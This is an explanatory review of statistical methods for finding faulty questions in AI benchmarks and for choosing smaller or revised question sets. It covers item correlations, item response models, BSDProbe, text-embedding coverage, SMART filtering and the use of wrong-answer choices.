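Faulty questions are a different problem, since their results can be perfectly repeatable. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, looked for such questions in nine benchmarks, using results from 40 to 91 models. They reasoned that a benchmark's average score fully summarizes a model's performance only if all the questions depend on one ability, in which case no two questions should correlate negatively. A question that correlates weakly or negatively with the others may be faulty.

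One audit averaged each question's tetrachoric correlations with all the others. Experts then examined the 50 most suspicious questions in each benchmark. For example, two medical professionals reviewed the medical questions, and a native speaker reviewed the Thai ones. In the benchmark where this method worked best, 42 of the 50 (84%) had real flaws.

Some of the faults they found are easy to understand:

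- The grading software for GSM8K accepted "$7" as the price of some popsicles and ice cream bars but rejected "$7.00".
- The answer key for an MMLU question on econometrics defines a parsimonious model as one that "includes too many variables".
- In a Thai grammar question, text-recognition software had apparently turned the digit for seven into the digit for three, so none of the options was correct.
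- A safety prompt in AIR-Bench used "bird" as slang for a woman. Models that misunderstood it and wrote about actual birds got better scores.

A faulty question can look like a test of a special skill, as the AIR-Bench prompt does. Models that understand slang do worse on it, so it could consistently favour weak models over strong ones.

A precision of 84% is hard to interpret without knowing how many faults a random sample would contain. An earlier revision of GSM8K identified 88 of 997 questions as invalid because of ambiguous wording or wrong answer keys. When Truong and colleagues checked the first 100 questions and also counted grading faults, they found about 30 invalid, 28 of them because of grading. A random sample of GSM8K questions would therefore also contain many faults.

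Wrong answer keys and bad grading matter most when models are close to the maximum score, because they then cause many of the models' remaining "errors". The earlier revision of GSM8K moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second-highest in the ranking.

The method worked better with more models and with models from more organisations, as the calculations above suggest it would. When the models are few or similar, many sound questions have low correlations by chance. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

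### Does a better statistic help?

*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) proposes a statistic that makes fewer assumptions. For each pair of questions, it measures how much of the variance in scores on one question can be explained by a never-decreasing function of scores on the other, with a sign showing whether the two move in the same direction. A question's *signed isotonic R²* is the average over all pairs that include it. For right-or-wrong questions, this amounts to squaring each correlation, keeping its sign, and averaging the results, but the statistic also works for questions with partial credit.

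They compared it with many other statistics on benchmarks where reviewers had already identified bad questions. The table gives the AUC, which here is the chance that a bad question looks more suspicious than a good one.

| Statistic | MMLU high school maths | GSM8K | Five other MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed isotonic R² | 0.908 | 0.873 | 0.861 |
| Ordinary correlation with other questions | 0.889 | 0.872 | 0.865 |
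| Correlation with the rest of the test | 0.789 | 0.870 | 0.871 |
| Discrimination in the two-parameter model | 0.711 | 0.873 | 0.837 |

The new statistic did best on high school maths, but was about as good as an ordinary correlation on the other two benchmarks. It also had the best average rank in a stress test that used random samples of only 50 models and 200 questions. But that average rank was 12.67 among dozens of statistics, so it was seldom the best in any one sample.

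The labels may be biased in favour of all these statistics because they came partly from the experts in *Fantastic Bugs*, who had reviewed questions with low correlations. A bad question that correlated well with the others may have gone unexamined and been counted as good.

Even with an AUC of 0.87, a faulty question in a benchmark with about 900 sound ones would have, on average, more than 100 sound questions ahead of it in the review queue. Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue describe their statistic as a way to decide what to review first. The statistic doesn't identify the cause of a low score, and it may flag too many questions if a benchmark measures several abilities.

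### When strong models reject the answer key

A wrong answer key should produce a more specific pattern than a low correlation. Weak models will sometimes choose the keyed answer, but strong models will increasingly reject it. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, built a test around this pattern. They used 114 models and 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks, some of which ask which of several responses is better. Like Zhou and colleagues' item response model, theirs adds a floor c and a ceiling d to the two-parameter formula:

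P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

They first estimated each language model's ability, mainly from questions on which better models did better. They then fitted each question's curve twice, once with d set to 1, so that the chance of matching the answer key rises towards certainty as ability increases, and once with d set to 0, so that it falls towards zero. If the falling curve fits better, the key is probably wrong.

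Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had wrong answer keys. Counting how many of the ten best models disagreed with the key did almost as well, at 91.5%, while counting disagreement among all the models gave 73.5%. Most of the improvement therefore came from giving more weight to strong models, and the statistical model added less.

These figures depend on labels from another language model, GPT-5.4, which combined the judgements of several strong models. If strong models share a misconception, they will reject a correct key, and the labelling system may make the same mistake. The 95% therefore partly measures how well strong models agree with one another. On GPQA Diamond, Land and Bikel instead assumed that every key was correct because experts had written the questions, so any real errors they found there would count as false alarms.

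Manual inspection supports many of the results. In one question about business etiquette in Japan, the preferred response wrongly claimed that women are expected to lead business meetings. Other wrong labels were carried over from an older benchmark into newer ones, or came from automatic rules that rewarded a response's format. Some questions had no single best answer, and these became more common further down the list.

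The test can't find a wrong answer key if every model gives the same answer, because the answers then don't vary with ability. Land and Bikel removed 1,685 such questions before fitting their model and separately examined those on which all the models disagreed with the key. Saturated questions and those that no model passes therefore need a different kind of check.

### BSDProbe: twenty answers to every question

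Hu and colleagues tested benchmark questions with a method called BSDProbe. They ordered six Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, by overall score on a benchmark and asked each one every question 20 times. On a typical question, the success rate should rise or stay level from the weakest model to the strongest. BSDProbe finds the best-fitting curve that never falls and flags the question if the success rates deviate from it by more than chance would explain.

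For example, BSDProbe flagged an MMLU question on logical fallacies that six models each answered 20 times. From the smallest model to the largest, the numbers of correct answers were 20, 0, 20, 19, 0 and 1. The best-fitting curve that never falls as model size increases is flat at 50%, which fits these results very badly. All 120 answers were either "irrelevant conclusion" or "ignoratio elenchi", two names for the same fallacy, but the answer key lists only the first as correct.

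This question measures which of two synonyms a model prefers. It separates the models sharply and consistently, in a way few others would, so an evaluator might mistake it for a useful distinctive question, and repeating the runs wouldn't reveal the problem.

In a flagged GSM8K problem, a man staples 30 reports every 15 minutes from 8:00 AM until 11:00 PM. The answer key gives 360, apparently because its author counted only to 11:00 AM. The three largest models gave the correct answer, 1,800, every time and scored zero. The second-smallest model answered 360 in 19 of its 20 runs.

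Hu and colleagues repeated the analysis with six Qwen2.5 models and with a mixed group of Llama, GLM and DeepSeek models. The table gives the share of questions that BSDProbe flagged:

| Benchmark | Qwen3 | Qwen2.5 | Mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 56% | 48% | 58% |
| MMLU | 32% | 27% | 31% |
| GSM8K | 9% | 4% | 28% |
| MATH | 8% | 4% | 7% |

Hu and colleagues point out that a model's specialisation or a scoring problem can also cause a flag, so a flag doesn't prove that a question is defective. This is especially clear for GPQA, since it is very unlikely that half of its questions are faulty. The two smallest Qwen3 models scored 29% and 30% on it, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A model that doesn't know the answer to a question but always picks the same option will pass either all 20 runs or none. This can easily put a weak model ahead of a stronger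 one on a sound question. MATH requires models to write an answer, so they are much less likely to be right by chance.

The share of flagged GSM8K questions rose from 4% to 28% when the models changed, although the questions and answer keys stayed the same. Most of the additional flags probably reflect differences between model families.

The low flag rates on MATH don't prove that it contains faulty questions. BSDProbe aims to flag no more than 5% of the questions on which success never falls as ability rises, so if it flags only a few per cent of a benchmark, all of those flags could be false alarms. The real false-alarm rate is probably below 5%, because the test allows for the worst case.

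### A rare skill can look like a fault

The audits all search for questions whose results are inconsistent with results on the rest of a benchmark. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that a valid question can also produce inconsistent results if it tests something the other questions don't.

Suppose five models out of 100 can read musical notation, and this skill is unrelated to their overall ability. A good question about sheet music would have a correlation of about zero with the rest of a general benchmark, as would a question with a random answer key. Even if the five best models had the skill, the correlation would still be fairly low. If ability is normally distributed, the highest possible correlation is 0.47 for a question that 5% of models pass, compared with 0.80 for one that half of them pass. A fixed cut-off for correlation is therefore biased against questions on rare skills,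 including difficult new ones.

Removing whatever disagrees with the majority can discard useful measurements. IFEval agreed least with the other benchmarks on its leaderboard, but it detected a repeatable effect of instruction tuning, and such a filter would have removed it first. Filtering single questions the same way would make a benchmark more consistent but narrower.

A negative correlation with other questions is better evidence that a question is faulty than a weak correlation is. Truong and colleagues show that when questions depend on several skills, their correlations should still be positive or zero, as long as the skills aren't negatively related and none of them lowers a model's chance on any question. Under those conditions, a rare skill alone would give a correlation near zero. A clearly negative correlation requires something that helps models on most questions but hurts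 them on this one. A wrong answer key can have this effect, but so can some real trade-offs, such as the one between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

Even on the benchmark where *Fantastic Bugs* had its best result, precision was 84%, meaning the experts found no clear flaw in eight of the 50 most suspicious questions. A developer who automatically deleted all 50 would lose these eight. Some may have had low correlations by chance, but others could have been among the few questions that tested something new.

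### Tests that separate faults from skills

Four tests can help to distinguish a rare skill from the other explanations. The table gives the result to expect from each one.

| Cause of the unusual pattern | Repeat the runs | Test new models | Ask experts | Write new questions on the same skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luck in single answers | Pattern changes | Pattern disappears | No fault | Pattern doesn't recur |
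| Accident of which models were tested | Pattern stays | Pattern disappears | No fault | Pattern doesn't recur |
| Wrong key or unclear wording | Pattern stays | Pattern usually stays | Fault | Pattern doesn't recur |
| Rare skill | Pattern stays | Pattern stays if some models have the skill | No fault | Pattern recurs |

An evaluator who reruns models to check whether a question is really unusual should use only the new answers. Including the answers that first made the question look unusual would count the same luck twice. The number of runs needed depends on the benchmark. When Hu and colleagues used only 5 of their 20 answers per model, BSDProbe's decision on whether to flag a question stayed the same for 94% of GSM8K questions but only 65% of GPQA questions. With 15 answers, the figure for GPQA rose to 90%. These percentages somewhat overstate the agreement, because the smaller sets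 were part of the 20 answers they were compared with.

**New models.** *Gulliksen's pool*, a paper on questionnaire design, recommends using one half of a large sample to identify problematic questions and the other half to check the result. Of the 600 useless questions above, 60 would exceed a correlation of 0.32 in the first group of 18 models, and only about six of those would do so again in a second group of 18. For smaller samples, an evaluator can resample the data to get a confidence interval for each question and flag only those whose whole interval lies outside the acceptable range.

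The second group should not consist of models closely related to the first, because related models can reproduce the same accidental pattern. It also has to include models with the skill. If 2% of models have it, a group of 18 has about a 70% chance of containing none, so a failure to reproduce the pattern doesn't prove that the skill doesn't exist.

**Expert review.** Reviewers should solve each question before they see the answer key. They should also review some unflagged questions without knowing which were flagged, because that knowledge may bias them toward finding a fault. To find grading faults, they need the models' answers as well as the question. Language models can do some of this reviewing. In *Fantastic Bugs*, OpenAI's o1 reviewed the first 100 GSM8K questions, and 98% of those it called invalid were invalid. Most of these had grading faults, which are easier to recognise than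 a subtle error in a medical question.

Expert review does not catch every invalid question either. The expert who examined GSM8K found 16 that the earlier revision had missed, although many people had used and studied that benchmark.

Writing new questions takes the most work of these tests, but it gives the most direct evidence of a skill. Suppose an evaluator writes ten new questions about musical notation, and that models with the skill pass each one 80% of the time, while models without it pass 20% of the time. If passing six or more counts as having the skill, the test will misclassify about 3% of the models that have it and fewer than 1% of those that don't. Ten questions are therefore enough to check whether the same five models stand out.

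The new questions should differ from the old one in everything except the skill being tested. For example, more questions about misspelled names with the right option in the same position would have reproduced the difference between the two Mistral 7B variants and seemed to confirm a difference in skill. A fault in the grading software would also recur if the same software graded the new questions.

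New questions can also reveal memorised answers, which the other tests may miss. Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model that scores other models' answers, agreed with 78% of the wrong labels they had detected, while similar models agreed with only 38%. They think its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to them. If a model has memorised the answer to a valid question, it will answer correctly every time, and an expert will find nothing wrong with the question. The model's advantage should disappear on questions written after its training ended.

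## Choosing questions for a new or revised benchmark

People use benchmarks to rank models, to estimate how often a model will succeed at a type of task, to check that it can handle a whole subject, and to catch rare but dangerous failures. A question that is ideal for one purpose can be useless for another, so a developer should decide on the purpose before choosing or deleting questions.

| Purpose | Questions it needs | Questions that every current model passes |
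|---|---|---|
| Rank models | Ones that separate models of similar ability | Mostly a waste of computing time |
| Estimate a success rate | A random sample of the real tasks | Keep in their true proportion |
| Cover a subject | A minimum number on every topic | Keep if the topic needs them |
| Catch rare dangerous failures | Many different situations in which a mistake would do serious harm | Keep |

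Suppose 90% of the queries at a support desk are about billing and 10% are about refunds, and a benchmark has equal numbers of each to test both properly. A model that handles 80% of billing queries and 40% of refund queries scores 60% on the benchmark, but it would succeed on 76% of real queries. The developer can correct for this by weighting the two scores 90 to 10. But if the developer deleted questions because every earlier model passed them, weighting can't show whether a new model would fail any of them.

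In a safety test, such a deletion can hide the failures the test is meant to detect. For example, a benchmark for health chatbots might include 300 questions in which a user proposes to take a dangerous dose of a common medicine. If all current models always advise against it, a method that selects questions by discrimination would discard all 300. Suppose a developer then trains a new version to be more agreeable, and it approves the overdose in 1% of such conversations. If its failures are independent, 300 questions have a 95% chance of catching at least one, while 30 questions have a 26% chance. If it fails for only one medicine, the variety of the questions matters more than their number.

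### A selection procedure

For a benchmark that mainly ranks models, a sensible order of work is:

1. Screen for defects with expert review, and rerun models on questions with odd results.
2. Set a minimum number of questions for each topic that the benchmark has to cover.
3. Add questions one at a time. Each time, take the question that most reduces the remaining uncertainty about results on the others, given the questions already chosen.
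4. Spread the difficulty. Between two equally useful questions, take the one at a level that the chosen set lacks, and include some that the best current models fail.
5. Check the set on models that played no part in choosing it, preferably newer and stronger ones, and compare it with a random set of the same size.
6. Keep a separate random sample of the whole pool for estimating success rates, because the average on a selected set is usually too high or too low.
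7. Recalibrate as models improve. Keep some old questions in each new version so that evaluators can link the scores.

### Six questions and two places

Suppose a developer has results from several hundred models on six questions but has room for only two of the questions. The table gives the correlation between the response patterns for each pair of questions. The last column gives each question's correlation with the total score on the other five.

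| Question | Models that pass | Correlation with 1, 2 and 3 | Correlation with 4 and 5 | Correlation with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Price after a discount | 50% | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| 2. The same sum, reworded | 50% | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| 3. Price before a discount | 50% | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| 4. Reading a timetable | 50% | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.42 |
| 5. Reading a bar chart | 30% | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.43 |
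| 6. A garbled riddle | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a developer picks the two questions with the highest individual scores, both will be among the three discount questions. If the developer instead starts with question 1 and adds the question that correlates least with it, the addition will be the riddle, which models answer by guessing.

The third step of the procedure instead measures how well the chosen questions predict the others. With one predictor, the share of variance predicted is the squared correlation. Question 1 predicts 81% of the variance in questions 2 and 3 and 9% in questions 4 and 5, so no other question is a better first choice. Once question 1 is chosen, question 2 adds little, so question 4 is a better second choice because it covers all of its own variance and predicts a good part of question 5's.

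| Pair | Variance accounted for in questions 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (highest individual scores) | 61% |
| 1 and 6 (least correlated) | 56% |
| 1 and 4, or 1 and 5 (best prediction) | 80% |
| Two of questions 1 to 5 at random, on average | 71% |

Both simple rules do worse than drawing two sound questions at random. Questions 4 and 5 tie for the second slot, and the developer should take question 5 because it is harder than question 1. Requiring at least one question per topic would produce the same kind of pair here. It might not in a larger benchmark, because topic labels can predict response patterns poorly, as the BigCodeBench results showed.

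Without the screening step, the prediction rule would also go wrong if there were a third place, because it would choose the riddle. Nothing predicts the riddle, so adding it accounts for one question's worth of variance, its own, while adding the remaining question of the pair 4 and 5 accounts for only 0.62 of a question. Screening has to come first because rerunning the models would show that the riddle's response pattern changes every time.

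The same contrast appears when choosing whole benchmarks rather than questions. Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, compares ways of choosing a few benchmarks to run and predicting a model's scores on the rest. Two methods come from research on sensor placement. The one based on entropy favours whichever benchmark the chosen ones predict worst, so it readily picks outliers. The one based on mutual information favours benchmarks that the unchosen ones predict well, and in an invented example it selects two near-duplicates. A third method, *facility location*, rates a selection by how well each benchmark can be predicted from the single chosen benchmark that predicts it best. Across eleven tables of real scores, it was never significantly worse than the two sensor methods or three simple baselines, and it was significantly better than each in about half to two thirds of the comparisons.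 It also performed well on models released later.

Choosing questions one at a time doesn't always find the best set, but for facility location it reaches at least 63% of the best possible value. This guarantee applies to the objective computed from estimated correlations and doesn't cover the accuracy of those estimates. The estimates are less reliable for single questions than for whole benchmarks, because correlations between single questions are weaker and noisier.

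The search is even harder when the benchmark must include a minimum number of questions from each of several overlapping categories. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) selects a fixed number of questions in each domain, and the 63% guarantee holds for that simple case. When all its other constraints are added, the method picks questions greedily and then repairs any violations, without a general guarantee. In the paper, labeling a typical domain takes two experts about ten hours in total. They label 120 to 160 questions and 60 to 80 pairs of questions, and at least a quarter of the labels are done twice to check agreement.

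### Before running any model

A new benchmark has no response matrix, so its developer can't calculate correlations. The developer can still screen questions and require minimum coverage. Experts can also guess how hard each question will be, though the difficulty labels on IndiaFinBench matched the results of only three of its twelve models. For the third step, the developer can use text similarity in place of similarity between response patterns.

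Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Coresets Before Score Sets*, using 61,498 prompts from 35 recent benchmarks and results from 18 leading models. They turned each prompt and its reference answer into an embedding, then used facility location to choose prompts that together resemble as much of the collection as possible. The table gives the error in the models' estimated scores as a percentage of their true scores. The capabilities are tool use, coding, instruction following, knowledge and mathematics.

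| Choice of prompts | Error per capability, 80 prompts | Error per capability, 200 prompts | Overall error, 80 prompts | Overall error, 200 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text coverage | 14% | 11% | 5% | 5% |
| Random | 21% | 17% | 8% | 8% |
| Highest correlation with total scores | 49% | 47% | 40% | 37% |
| Hardest | 69% | 68% | 69% | 68% |

Choosing the prompts with the highest individual scores failed badly here too. Yao and colleagues explain that such lists tend to draw most of their prompts from a single benchmark. The errors are also large because the estimates are plain averages, and models score low on the hardest prompts. A conversion curve could correct much of that, so the last row doesn't show that hard prompts rank models badly.

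Text coverage clearly beat random choice, but it is less certain why. MMLU and MMLU-Pro supply at least 39% of the prompts, so a random draw from the whole collection will often miss small benchmarks. The main version of text coverage treats each benchmark separately. A second version that doesn't do this also beat random choice, but it would tend to spread its choices across benchmarks too, because their prompts read differently. Drawing a few random prompts from every benchmark might have produced much of the same improvement. The method also isn't entirely independent of model results, since Yao and colleagues used 12 of the 18 models to tune one of its settings.

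Their results do show why text embeddings, which don't depend on the models tested, can be preferable to response patterns when few models are available. They estimated question properties from three different groups of 12 models and compared the resulting similarities between questions. The Spearman correlation between similarities from different groups ranged from 0.30 to 0.92, depending on the benchmark.

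Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is More*, report a much larger reduction in a specialised field. Their test set has 109,043 questions about the mobile network standards of 3GPP, an international standards body. They trained a small language model on similar questions, used it to embed the test questions, and grouped these into 100 clusters. They kept a tenth of each cluster, including questions near the centre and near the edge. The reduced set's ranking of five models had a Spearman's rho of 0.98 with the full set's ranking.

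That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Two of the five models tied on the full test, and the smaller set broke the tie but kept the other three in order. The other gaps were all more than 4 points, while a random tenth of the test, about 10,900 questions, would have a standard error of about 0.45 points. A random tenth would therefore almost certainly preserve that order too.

The selected set may even be less accurate than a random one. Its scores were off by 0.7 points on average, while a random sample of that size should be off by less than 0.4. Song and colleagues report that their method beat random sampling, but elsewhere they say they selected the comparison set using an untrained model's embeddings. The second description must be closer to the truth, because one model's score on the comparison set was 6.4 points too high, about 15 times the standard error of a random sample.

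*Scales++* chooses questions by what they demand of a model instead of by how similar their text is. GPT-4o rates every question from 0 to 5 on 16 demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of social science, and the method picks questions with different profiles. *Scales++* tests this on Humanity's Last Exam with six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7. With 1% of the questions, the average error was 3.5 points, compared with 5.3 for random choice. With 2%, the errors were 2.9 and 3.2, so most of the advantage disappeared. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the two methods did equally well with 2% of the questions.

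Developers can also use the ratings to find possible repetition before testing any model. Only 52% of GSM8K's questions had a unique profile of demands, compared with at least 84% on each of the other five benchmarks in the leaderboard. Questions with the same profile are not necessarily redundant, but a developer could reasonably review them together.

For a developer who has no model results yet, choosing questions at random within fixed topic quotas is a strong option. Choosing questions whose text covers a wide range may work better when the budget is very small. Once the first models have been tested, the developer should use their results to guide the selection instead.

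### Language models as judges of discrimination

Asking a language model to predict which questions will separate strong from weak test-takers would take even less effort. Two studies have tested such predictions, both with human test-takers.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, asked 42 language models, each with four different prompts, to predict the discrimination of 793 questions from Cambridge English reading tests. The examiners had measured each question's discrimination on real candidates. Within each level of English, the median correlation between predicted and measured discrimination was 0.012. The best of the 168 combinations of model and prompt reached 0.172, which is partly luck because it is the highest of so many results.

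The researchers then had the models answer the questions, and calculated each question's correlation with the models' scores on the rest. This measure did better, correlating at 0.231 with how well the questions discriminate among people. It could help a little in deciding which questions to review first. If reviewers checked the 20% of questions with the lowest correlations, they would find 41% of the questions that discriminate poorly among people, about twice as many as by chance. But roughly three in four of the questions they checked would be fine.

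Worden, Heffernan and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational ASSIST*, gave four open models pairs of school mathematics problems and asked which one better separated strong pupils from weak ones. The correct answers came from data on 1.7 million responses by 5,000 pupils. The models were right 31% to 47% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. When asked which problem was harder, they were right 64% to 69% of the time.

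Scores below chance suggest a systematic mistake. The lowest-scoring model, GPT-OSS-120B, was right on 38% of pairs with a small difference in discrimination and on only 24% of pairs with a larger one. Unreadable answers counted as wrong, which may have lowered the scores slightly. Worden and colleagues suspect that the models treat harder problems as more discriminating. In the Cambridge data, however, harder questions tended to discriminate less, with a correlation of −0.37. A developer who asks a language model for discriminating questions may therefore get difficult ones instead.

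Neither study tested whether language models can predict which questions separate other language models. The 0.231 from Chen and colleagues suggests that this is quite a different problem from predicting which questions separate people, because the questions that separated their 42 models were mostly different ones. Language models might be better or worse at it. Until someone tests this, a pilot run on a varied group of models is a much safer guide than a language model's predictions.

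### Revising a benchmark with SMART filtering

An existing benchmark gives its developer more to work with. Gupta, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets*, tested a revision procedure on three multiple-choice benchmarks: ARC, MMLU and CommonsenseQA. After removing exact copies and sections that didn't fit the rest, they applied three filters:

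- The first removes easy questions, defined as those that seven strong open models all answer correctly with a confidence above 0.8. It keeps a random 10% of them.
- The second removes questions that all seven models answer correctly, with the same confidence, when they see only the answer options.
- The third groups questions with very similar embeddings and removes a random half of each group.

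The researchers then tested 29 models and compared their scores with their human-preference ratings on Arena.

| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions after | Reduction | Correlation with Arena, original | Filtered | Random set of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 3,530 | 1,097 | 68.9% | 0.783 | 0.845 | 0.774 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 8,000 | 43.0% | 0.764 | 0.776 | 0.767 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 802 | 34.3% | 0.666 | 0.660 | 0.659 |

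The order of the models hardly changed, with a Kendall's tau of at least 0.95 on each benchmark. Agreement with human preferences improved noticeably on ARC, but the changes on MMLU and CommonsenseQA were too small to mean much with 29 models. The random sets had nearly the same agreement with human preferences as the full benchmarks, so on MMLU and CommonsenseQA a developer could have saved as much computing time by using a random set instead of the filter.

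Deleting unanimous questions can't change a correlation, so the improvement on ARC must come from removing questions on which models differed. Many of these were probably questions that the seven strong models passed and some weaker ones failed. Removing them gives less weight to differences among weak models, which suits a benchmark for strong models but not one for small models that run on a phone.

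Filtering also lowers scores, which Gupta and colleagues take as a sign that the benchmarks still have room to measure progress. The score of the best model on ARC, Qwen2-72B, fell from 93.9% to 83.0%. But by a rough count, it made 215 mistakes on the full benchmark and 186 on the filtered one. Its score fell because filtering removed mostly questions it had answered correctly, so the questions it could still improve on were already in the full benchmark.

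The second filter is meant to catch questions that models memorised in training. It would also catch questions whose options give away the answer, for example because only one is plausible. Either problem is a good reason to review the question.

The procedure's main weakness is that it can't detect wrong answer keys. Gupta and colleagues also tried to remove questions with wrong keys, but the results were unsatisfactory, and they warn that filtering may increase the share of such questions. A question with a wrong key will rarely be removed as easy, because strong models don't all agree with the key. If 2% of the original ARC questions had wrong keys and the filters removed none of them, the share would rise to 6.4%. A developer should therefore audit the answer keys before filtering.

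Keeping a tenth of the easy questions is a sensible precaution that other revisions could copy, because it gives the developer some chance of noticing that a new model has lost a basic ability. A tenth is too few to test for dangerous failures, as the overdose example showed.

### Fewer questions, different questions, or more from each

A shorter benchmark makes sense when evaluators run it often, the models they compare have widely different scores, and the questions overlap heavily. With a residual correlation of 0.01, for example, 1,000 questions provide as much information as 91 independent ones, and a random 500 of them still provide as much as 83. Developers who test many versions of a model during training can use the short set every day and the full one before a release. Cutting questions is a mistake when the aim is to separate two leading models whose scores differ by a point, because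 even the full benchmark is probably too small for that.

Writing more questions helps in that case only if they differ from the old ones. Another 1,000 questions of the same kind would raise the benchmark's effective size from 91 independent questions to 95. If the new 1,000 came from a different source, and models' errors on them were unrelated to their errors on the old ones, the effective size would be about 182. New questions are also the only remedy when the best models answer nearly everything correctly or when the benchmark omits an important skill. The developer should write several questions for each new skill.

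A third approach is to get more information from each answer by recording which wrong option a model chose, as MetaEval does. In one ARC question the right answer is the Sun, and "Saturn" attracts models with partial knowledge. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a version of the *nominal response model*, which the psychometrician R. Darrell Bock published in 1972. It turns option scores into probabilities in the same way as MetaEval, but the score of option k is a_k θ + c_k, where θ is the model's ability, c_k is the option's general appeal, and a_k is how that appeal changes with ability. Suppose that at some level of ability half the models choose the right answer, a quarter choose a near miss and a quarter choose an absurd option. Let a be 1 for the right answer, 0.5 for the near miss and −1.5 for the absurd option. Recording only whether the answer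 was right gives 0.56 of Fisher information about θ. Also recording which wrong option a model chose adds the probability of a wrong answer (0.5) times the variance of a among the wrong answers (1), for a total of 1.06.

Fei and colleagues fitted their model to the answers that 189 language models gave to 31,554 questions from 14 benchmarks. Including which wrong option a language model chose increased the information from each question by 101% on average, enough to cut the standard error by about 29%. The information increased on every benchmark.

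The benefit is greatest for short tests. With the whole collection, ability estimates from right-or-wrong results alone had a Spearman's rho of 0.98 with those from the full information, which left little room for improvement. The ranking from only the 41 most informative questions had a Kendall's tau of 0.85 with the full ranking. That is high for such a short test, but it still means that about 7 or 8 in every 100 pairs of models were in the wrong order. Many of the pairs were also easy to order, because the models range from 70 million parameters to recent frontier systems.

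A benchmark that records which wrong options language models choose also needs a good statistical model to interpret them. Language models favour certain answer letters, differ in how confident they are, and fall back on habits when a question is too hard. Fei and colleagues allow for all three, and their ability estimates had a Spearman's rho of 0.92 with Arena ratings for 48 models. Two versions of Bock's original model, which use the wrong options without these corrections, reached only 0.77 and 0.83, below the 0.87 for plain accuracy.

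The method is also limited to multiple-choice questions, and Fei and colleagues fitted it to the probability that each model gave to every option, with step-by-step reasoning turned off. These probabilities are unavailable for many of the strongest systems, and models that reason before answering don't have a single probability for each option. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* partly solves this by combining the probability of the right answer, where it is available, with right-or-wrong results elsewhere. In simulations, adding models with probabilities improved the estimates of question properties more than adding the same number with right-or-wrong results. But adding noisy right-or-wrong results to an already precise set of probabilities sometimes made the estimates worse, because the paper's method gave both kinds equal weight.

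Even when probabilities are unavailable, an evaluator can store the option that each model chose. This takes almost no extra work or storage, and it lets others rescore the answers later or discover that half the models chose the same option instead of the one in the answer key.
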